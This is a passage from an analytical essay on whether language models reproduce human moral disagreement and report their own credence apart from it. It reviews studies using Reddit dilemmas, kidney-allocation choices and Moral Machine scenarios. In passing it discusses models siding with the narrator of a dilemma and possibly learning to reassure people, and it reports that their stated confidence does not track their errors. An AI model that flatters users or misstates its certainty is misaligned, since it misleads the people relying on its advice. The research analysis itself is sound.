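The disclosure would help, but the combined weights would be hard to interpret. Suppose a model gives advice on the future of pig farms. Animal scientists, of whom 20% think factory farming is not wrong, get double weight because of what they know. Farm workers, of whom 80% think it is not wrong, get double weight because their jobs are at stake. Everyone else, of whom 60% think it is not wrong, gets single weight. The weighted average of the three shares is 52%. This is not the share of any actual population that holds the view, and it isn't a sensible credence either, because the workers' stake gives them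 a claim to a say in the decision but doesn't make them better judges of the ethics.

We might consult people because they have a claim on a decision or because their opinions are evidence about what is right, and these two reasons can select entirely different people. For a school canteen's menu, the right reference population is the pupils. A six-year-old's claim to a lunch she will eat is as good as anyone's, although her views on animal ethics are poor evidence about whether eating meat is wrong. Suppose that 50 vets have spent years inspecting factory farms in another country, and 35 of them think eating the meat is wrong. They have no claim on this school's menu. A pupil who wonders whether to eat the pork has good reason to find out what they saw, but not to adopt 0.7 as her credence that eating it is wrong. If the school later admits 100 more vegetarians, the cook should change the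 menu, but the vets' opinions are as good evidence as they were before.

The people most affected by a practice often have evidence about it that others lack, which gives two reasons to weight their opinions more heavily. In 1958, Black Americans were among those most harmed by bans on interracial marriage, and they were also well placed to know what the bans did. But the people affected may also have a strong interest in one answer, as pig farmers do when asked whether pig farming is wrong. Pigs have the most at stake in that question, but they can't answer surveys, so no choice of weights will make a survey represent them.

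A developer can usually learn whom a model serves from sales records or sign-up forms, but it is much harder to find out who is likely to be right about the ethics of eating meat. Researchers often use whatever survey already exists. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the World Values Survey grew out of a European project and that its questions carry Western assumptions. They also acknowledge that Reddit's users, whose posts OpinionGPT learned from, are mostly young. Reddit's users might be a suitable reference population for a tool for the site's moderators. A hospital that used them for a patients' chatbot would be matching people who are neither its patients nor especially likely to be right about medical ethics.

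## Do current models match human disagreement, and can they report it apart from their own doubt?

In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues found early evidence that standard alignment training moves models away from the spread of human answers. Lake and colleagues give a more favourable reading in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, arguing that variety once seen across many replies now appears within each longer one. Both accounts can be true. For example, a model might explain both sides at length when asked an open question about factory-farmed meat, yet pick "not wrong" every time when limited to two words.

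In most of the later experiments, models are asked for a single verdict, so the results can show the narrowing but not the fuller replies. The newest model in the experiments below is GPT-5, from August 2025, and more recent models may behave differently.

### Real dilemmas from Reddit

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models on 1,618 real dilemmas from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. One came from a parent of two who could afford to help pay for a brother's graduate school but didn't want to. Language models are trained on a lot of Reddit text, and they tend to side with whoever is telling the story. To limit both problems, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each post without the forum's style, then kept only the 7.2% that GPT-4o-mini never recognized as coming from the forum.

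Each dilemma in a 2025 preprint by Russo and colleagues had, on average, 32 human verdicts of "acceptable" or "unacceptable". The researchers asked each model about a dilemma as many times as people had judged it, then compared the shares of "acceptable" verdicts. The average gap was 25 percentage points for the best OpenAI models, 28 for Anthropic's Claude models, and 22 for a "council" that mixed verdicts from all the models. Models came close to the human shares where nearly everyone agreed. Where people split almost evenly, the gap grew to about 30 points for the council and 34 for the OpenAI models, because models often gave the same verdict, usually "acceptable", nearly every time.

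The average gaps are weak evidence that the models match human disagreement. The preprint describes the groups of dilemmas at each level of agreement, from 50% to 100%, as nearly equal in size. If so, the majority's share averages about 75%, and a program that put 50% on each verdict for every dilemma would have an average gap of about 25 points, the same as the best OpenAI models. A program that always sided with the majority would do equally well.

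Russo and colleagues also compared the reasons people and models gave. They used a program to pick out the values in each explanation, such as autonomy or honesty, and sorted them into 60 kinds. The ten most common made up 81.6% of the values models mentioned but only 35.2% of those people mentioned.

This suggested a way to make the models' verdicts more varied. The researchers counted how often people mention each value when discussing a given topic. Before each verdict, they drew a few values at random, with common ones more likely to be drawn, and told the model to judge the dilemma by those. The prompt never included the human verdicts. The average gap fell from 22 points to 8, and on the most divisive dilemmas from 31 to 5. On 300 dilemmas not used to build the method, it fell from 24 to 11.

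That is a large improvement in population match, but the variety comes from randomly drawing the values in each prompt. One prompt tells the model to weigh autonomy and the next tells it to weigh compassion, and the model may give a firm verdict each time. Thirty-two such prompts produce something like 32 respondents, but they don't show how unsure any respondent is or what credence the model would give the verdict without assigned values. The draw also depends on how often Reddit users mention autonomy, which is poor evidence of how much autonomy matters.

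Most people who ask for advice see only one reply, so Russo and colleagues also tested an Overton-style version that merged several value profiles into a single explanation. They showed 100 participants five dilemmas each, and every dilemma came with an ordinary explanation and a merged one. Participants rated the merged explanations as clearly more pluralistic but preferred them in only 51.6% of comparisons.

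### Two patients and one kidney

When 40 people in 100 choose one option and 60 choose the other, that doesn't show whether anyone found the choice hard. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) studied disagreement between people separately from hesitation within one person. The questions are about which of two patients, described by age, drinking habits and number of dependents, should receive the only available kidney.

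Eight models each answered 14 such questions 60 times. People chose the less popular patient in 17.31% of their answers. The models' share ranged from 0.24% for Llama-3.3-70B, or two answers in 840, to 6.19% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Dickerson and colleagues then added the option of flipping a coin. People chose it at a fairly steady rate across the questions, while the models rarely did, though Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more than the others. The researchers tried other wordings, including "Both patients deserve the kidney" and "I need more information". Some models responded slightly to the wording, but all remained far more decisive than people.

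Choosing a coin flip is closer to expressing moral uncertainty than giving a verdict is, but people can choose it without being uncertain. One person might flip the coin because she can't decide whether age should count. Another might be certain that both patients have an equal claim and think a coin is the only fair way to choose between them. He has no moral doubt, so a model that copied his answer wouldn't be expressing any.

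The researchers also fine-tuned four small open models on the choices of 132 people, using 30 choices from each person for training and ten for testing. The best of them, Qwen-3-14B, matched people's choices 58% of the time before training and 77% afterwards. With the coin flip available, its match rate rose from 45% to 66%. None of the models flipped the coin before training. All did so fairly often afterwards, but more than 60% of their flips came where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

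Dickerson and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does not teach a model when indecision is appropriate. Part of the problem may be the test, because the prompts described the patients but not the person choosing. Suppose that on each question, a random 30% of people flip the coin. A model that flipped 30% of the time would match the population perfectly. Compared with any one person, though, 70% of its flips would come where that person had chosen a patient, and it would miss 70% of that person's flips.

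### Adding noise to the trolley problem

If models are too decisive, a developer could add randomness. Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, tried this on 32 open models, using dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked people whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The dilemmas varied along nine dimensions, such as young against old or many people against few. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave to each of the two options.

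Confidence varied more between models than between dilemmas. Most of the Gemma models were confident about nearly everything, and the Llama models were much less so. People strongly prefer saving more lives but are quite divided over whether a car should swerve or stay on course, whereas most models were about equally confident on both questions. Confidence that depends mainly on the model is unlikely to be a good measure of how hard a moral question is.

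Kwon and colleagues then switched on attention dropout, which randomly ignores some of the connections a model uses to relate words to one another. At the higher of two settings, 24 of the 32 models moved closer to people's average preferences, seven moved further away and one stayed the same. Llama-3.1-70B's distance from those preferences fell from 0.70 to 0.55, one of the two best scores.

Noise can improve a model's score for matching human choices without improving its judgement. Suppose people spare the young over the old in 75% of choices, a margin of 50 points. A model that always spares the young has a margin of 100 points. If noise reverses a quarter of its choices, its margin falls to 50, exactly the same as people's.

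Kwon and colleagues' measurements cast doubt on their description of their method as a way to reduce overconfidence. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is 1 when a model puts 50% on each option and 0 when it is certain. Dropout barely changed the average entropy within single dilemmas, but it raised the entropy of the model's average answer across all the dilemmas. A model that is certain of option 1 in half the dilemmas and of option 2 in the rest scores 1 on this overall measure, even though it has no doubt about any of them. So dropout made the models' choices vary more from one dilemma to the next without making the models less sure about each one.

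Kwon and colleagues ask whether designers should want systems that copy human judgement at all, and they warn that extra randomness may be undesirable when the stakes are high.

A simpler adjustment has a similar effect. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* tests raising the "temperature" of a small Llama model, which spreads its probabilities more evenly without changing their order. Using one temperature for all questions cut the model's average distance from Americans' survey answers from 0.22 to 0.17. Training on survey answers cut it to 0.13 on new questions. A single temperature contains no information about opinion on any particular issue, so some of the original mismatch came from the model putting too much probability on its top answers.

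### Building a population from small groups

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, try to add variety only where people disagree. For a given question and country, a language model picks characteristics that seem relevant, such as age, gender, education or religion. The researchers then use public statistics to form groups with those characteristics. The model writes several perspectives for each group and predicts how someone with each perspective would answer. Averaging the predictions gives an estimate for the country. The method uses survey answers only to check the result.

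Tests of the method used four small open models and GlobalOpinionQA, which covers 2,088 questions and 131 countries. The method's mismatch with the surveys was 8.4% to 26.4% lower than that of Modular Pluralism, the system built from community-trained models.

Wu and colleagues try to fix "majority-default collapse", where a model puts most of its probability on one answer although many people give others. In 56.8% of the 28,763 combinations of question and country, no answer had more than 60% support, and most of the improvement from their method came from these cases. On one question, the most popular answer had only 30% support, but asking the model directly still produced an estimate concentrated on one option. Their method reduced the mismatch from 0.169 to 0.019. Where people largely agreed, its estimates stayed about as concentrated as those of the other methods.

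The method worked slightly better when every group counted equally than when groups counted in proportion to their size. Wu and colleagues found that its predictions tended to be less accurate for larger groups, so giving those groups less weight reduced the error. They don't recommend equal weights as a general rule. The result also shows that a method can closely match a country's opinions while getting the sizes of its groups wrong.

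The study's opening example, attitudes to vaccination, shows a limit on what its results can tell us about moral uncertainty. These attitudes vary with people's trust in institutions, religion and experience, even where the medical evidence is clear. An official planning a vaccination campaign needs an accurate estimate of that spread, but a patient who asks whether the vaccine works should get an answer based on the evidence instead. Every score in the study measures distance from survey answers, so the scores don't test credences.

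### Two readings of a concentrated answer

Suppose a model is asked about factory-farmed meat 100 times and answers "not wrong" every time. Training may have destroyed the diversity of its answers, so that it gives this one regardless of the reasons for others. Or "not wrong" may be its best guess, made on good grounds.

Counting the answers doesn't distinguish between these readings. A model that always gives its likelier answer would answer "not wrong" 100 times whether its credence was 0.6 or 0.99. So would a model that had only learned to reassure people. The table lists some checks that would help.

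| Check | If training has destroyed the diversity | If the answer is a justified best guess |
|---|---|---|
| Ask what share of people disagree | The estimate is close to zero | The estimate is close to the survey's |
| Reword the question or swap the options | The answer may change | The answer stays the same |
| Supply a strong new argument | Nothing much changes | The stated confidence moves |
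| Ask factual questions that many people get wrong | The model repeats popular mistakes or favours one option | The model is right more often than the majority |

Some of the evidence so far counts against the favourable reading. In the Reddit dilemmas, models usually answered "acceptable" when people were evenly split. The models might have good reasons to be lenient, but another obvious explanation is their tendency to side with the narrator, which rewriting the posts may not have fully removed.

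The kidney study provides clearer evidence. When two patients differed only in their number of dependents, GPT-4o favoured the one with more dependents, as most people did, and Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the one with fewer. If there is a right answer, one of these models was decisively wrong. Dickerson and colleagues also tested cases that earlier researchers had chosen because they divide people, and in several of them most models preferred the patient most people had not chosen. The majority may have been wrong in those cases, but the models often let one feature override everything else. Both DeepSeek models, for example, always chose the younger patient, regardless of how ill she was or how much she drank.

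A model can also partly fit both readings. It might estimate the split of opinion accurately but have no good reason for its own answer. Passing every check in the table would show that a model generally responds to reasons, but its verdict on meat could still be wrong.

### Describing a split and sampling from it

In the first check in the table, a model describes people's opinions, which is a different task from reproducing them. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto compared three ways of getting a group's opinions out of a model. They read off the probability it gave each answer, had it generate a series of simulated answers, and asked it to state what percentage of the group would choose each option. Czolgowski and Iyasele report that the stated percentages came closest to the human figures. Models that could describe a group's opinions accurately often failed to reproduce them when generating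 answers one at a time.

People have a similar difficulty. Most know that a fair coin lands heads half the time, but if you ask them to invent a series of tosses, they tend to switch between heads and tails too often.

The Reddit and kidney studies asked models the same questions many times and compared the pattern of answers with people's. The models didn't reproduce human disagreement, but they may still contain accurate information about it that repeated questioning doesn't reveal.

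Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, tested how well models match human disagreement on moral questions. A sample of 727 Americans, representative in age, gender and ethnicity, rated 144 short scenarios from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral). The researchers asked four models to rate each scenario 500 times. They also asked the models to estimate either the proportion of people who would choose each rating, or the average and standard deviation (a measure of spread) of people's ratings.

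Asking a model the same question 500 times was generally among the worst ways to recover the spread of human answers, and asking directly for the distribution worked better. Asking for proportions was among the best methods for GPT-5, but smaller models sometimes struggled with it. Qwen-3-32B gave usable proportions for only 81 of the 144 scenarios and did better when asked for the average and the spread. On questions about family life from a survey of 32 countries, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 also did worst when the researchers relied on repeated answers.

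The comparison is slightly unfair to repeated questioning. In the moral scenarios, the repeated prompt asked for a moral rating, whereas the direct prompts asked what people would say. A model that gives the same rating 500 times might be applying a settled judgement instead of failing to imitate Americans. The family survey avoids this problem because its repeated prompt told the model to answer as one randomly chosen participant. The direct methods still did better there.

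### Estimating disagreement and estimating error

Wagner and Abend propose that models state probabilities in words instead of sampling from them. A reply could then include both the share of people who hold a view and the model's own credence in it. This helps only if the model can produce two different numbers and both are reliable.

Dillion and colleagues came close to testing this. In a single prompt, they asked three OpenAI models to rate each scenario, estimate how much people's ratings would vary, and state their confidence, from 1 to 7, in their own rating. The table gives the correlations with the actual results. A correlation of 1 or −1 is a perfect relationship, and 0 is no relationship.

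| Relationship | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's estimate of the spread and the actual spread of human ratings | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Model's confidence and the actual spread of human ratings | −0.22 | −0.32 | −0.44 |
| Model's confidence and the size of its error | −0.21 | 0.20 | −0.02 |

GPT-5 was fairly good at predicting which scenarios would divide people, but its confidence did not indicate how far off its own ratings were. If confidence were useful, the correlations in the bottom row would be strongly negative, because errors would shrink as confidence rose. GPT-4o-mini was slightly more confident when its ratings were further off.

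Dillion and colleagues count a model as wrong to the extent that its rating differs from the average human rating. So even a strongly negative correlation would have shown only that the model could tell when its rating was far from the average, not that its moral credences were calibrated.

The middle row is harder to interpret. GPT-5 was less confident in its own rating when people disagreed with one another. That might be sensible, since disagreement among thoughtful people is a reason for doubt, or the confidence score might partly be an estimate of public agreement. A further result fits the second explanation. When GPT-5 was more confident in its own rating, its stated proportions also tended to match people's more closely (confidence and mismatch correlated at −0.33 to −0.40). But scenarios on which everyone agrees are probably easier both to rate and to predict, which could produce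 the same pattern. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

### A reply with three separate items

A reply to someone who asks whether eating factory-farmed meat is wrong could keep the numbers apart like this:

1. Share of opinion: in a survey of 100 people, 60 said that eating factory-farmed meat is not wrong and 40 said that it is. This describes those 100 people and no one else.
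2. Credence: the credence that it is not wrong is about 0.3. This figure rests on the arguments below. The survey hardly affects it, because most of the people who answered probably eat meat and grew up with the same habits.
3. Reasons: the main question is whether an animal's suffering counts as much as a person's. The credence that it does is 0.7. If it does, eating the meat is very probably wrong (0.95), because pigs and chickens on these farms suffer a great deal for a modest benefit to people. If animals have no moral standing, it is probably fine (0.95), although the farms may still harm people, for example by breeding resistant bacteria. Someone who puts the first figure at 0.3 instead of 0.7 should have a credence of about 0.7 that eating the meat is not wrong.

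The figures are invented but consistent. Weighting the two conditional answers by the credences of 0.7 and 0.3 gives 0.68 for "wrong" and 0.32 for "not wrong". A reader who disagrees with the model's 0.3 can see from the reply that it is separate from the survey's 0.6, and can replace it with her own credence.

Each item needs a different check. A developer can compare the share with the survey and the factual claims about pigs and bacteria with research. She has no answer key for the credence, but she can test whether it responds to evidence as a credence should. She could tell the model that a catchy advertising campaign has raised the share of people who say "not wrong" from 60 to 80. The reported share should rise to 80, and the credence should not change. She could then give the model strong new evidence that pigs suffer more than people had thought. The credence in "not wrong" should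 fall, and the reported share should stay at 80 until somebody repeats the survey.

None of the experiments above includes this test. It would be easy to run, and it could catch a model that had learned to report two numbers but derived both from the answer's popularity. If the model's credence rose as advertising made the answer more popular, it would be treating popularity as evidence despite being told that the new support came from a jingle.
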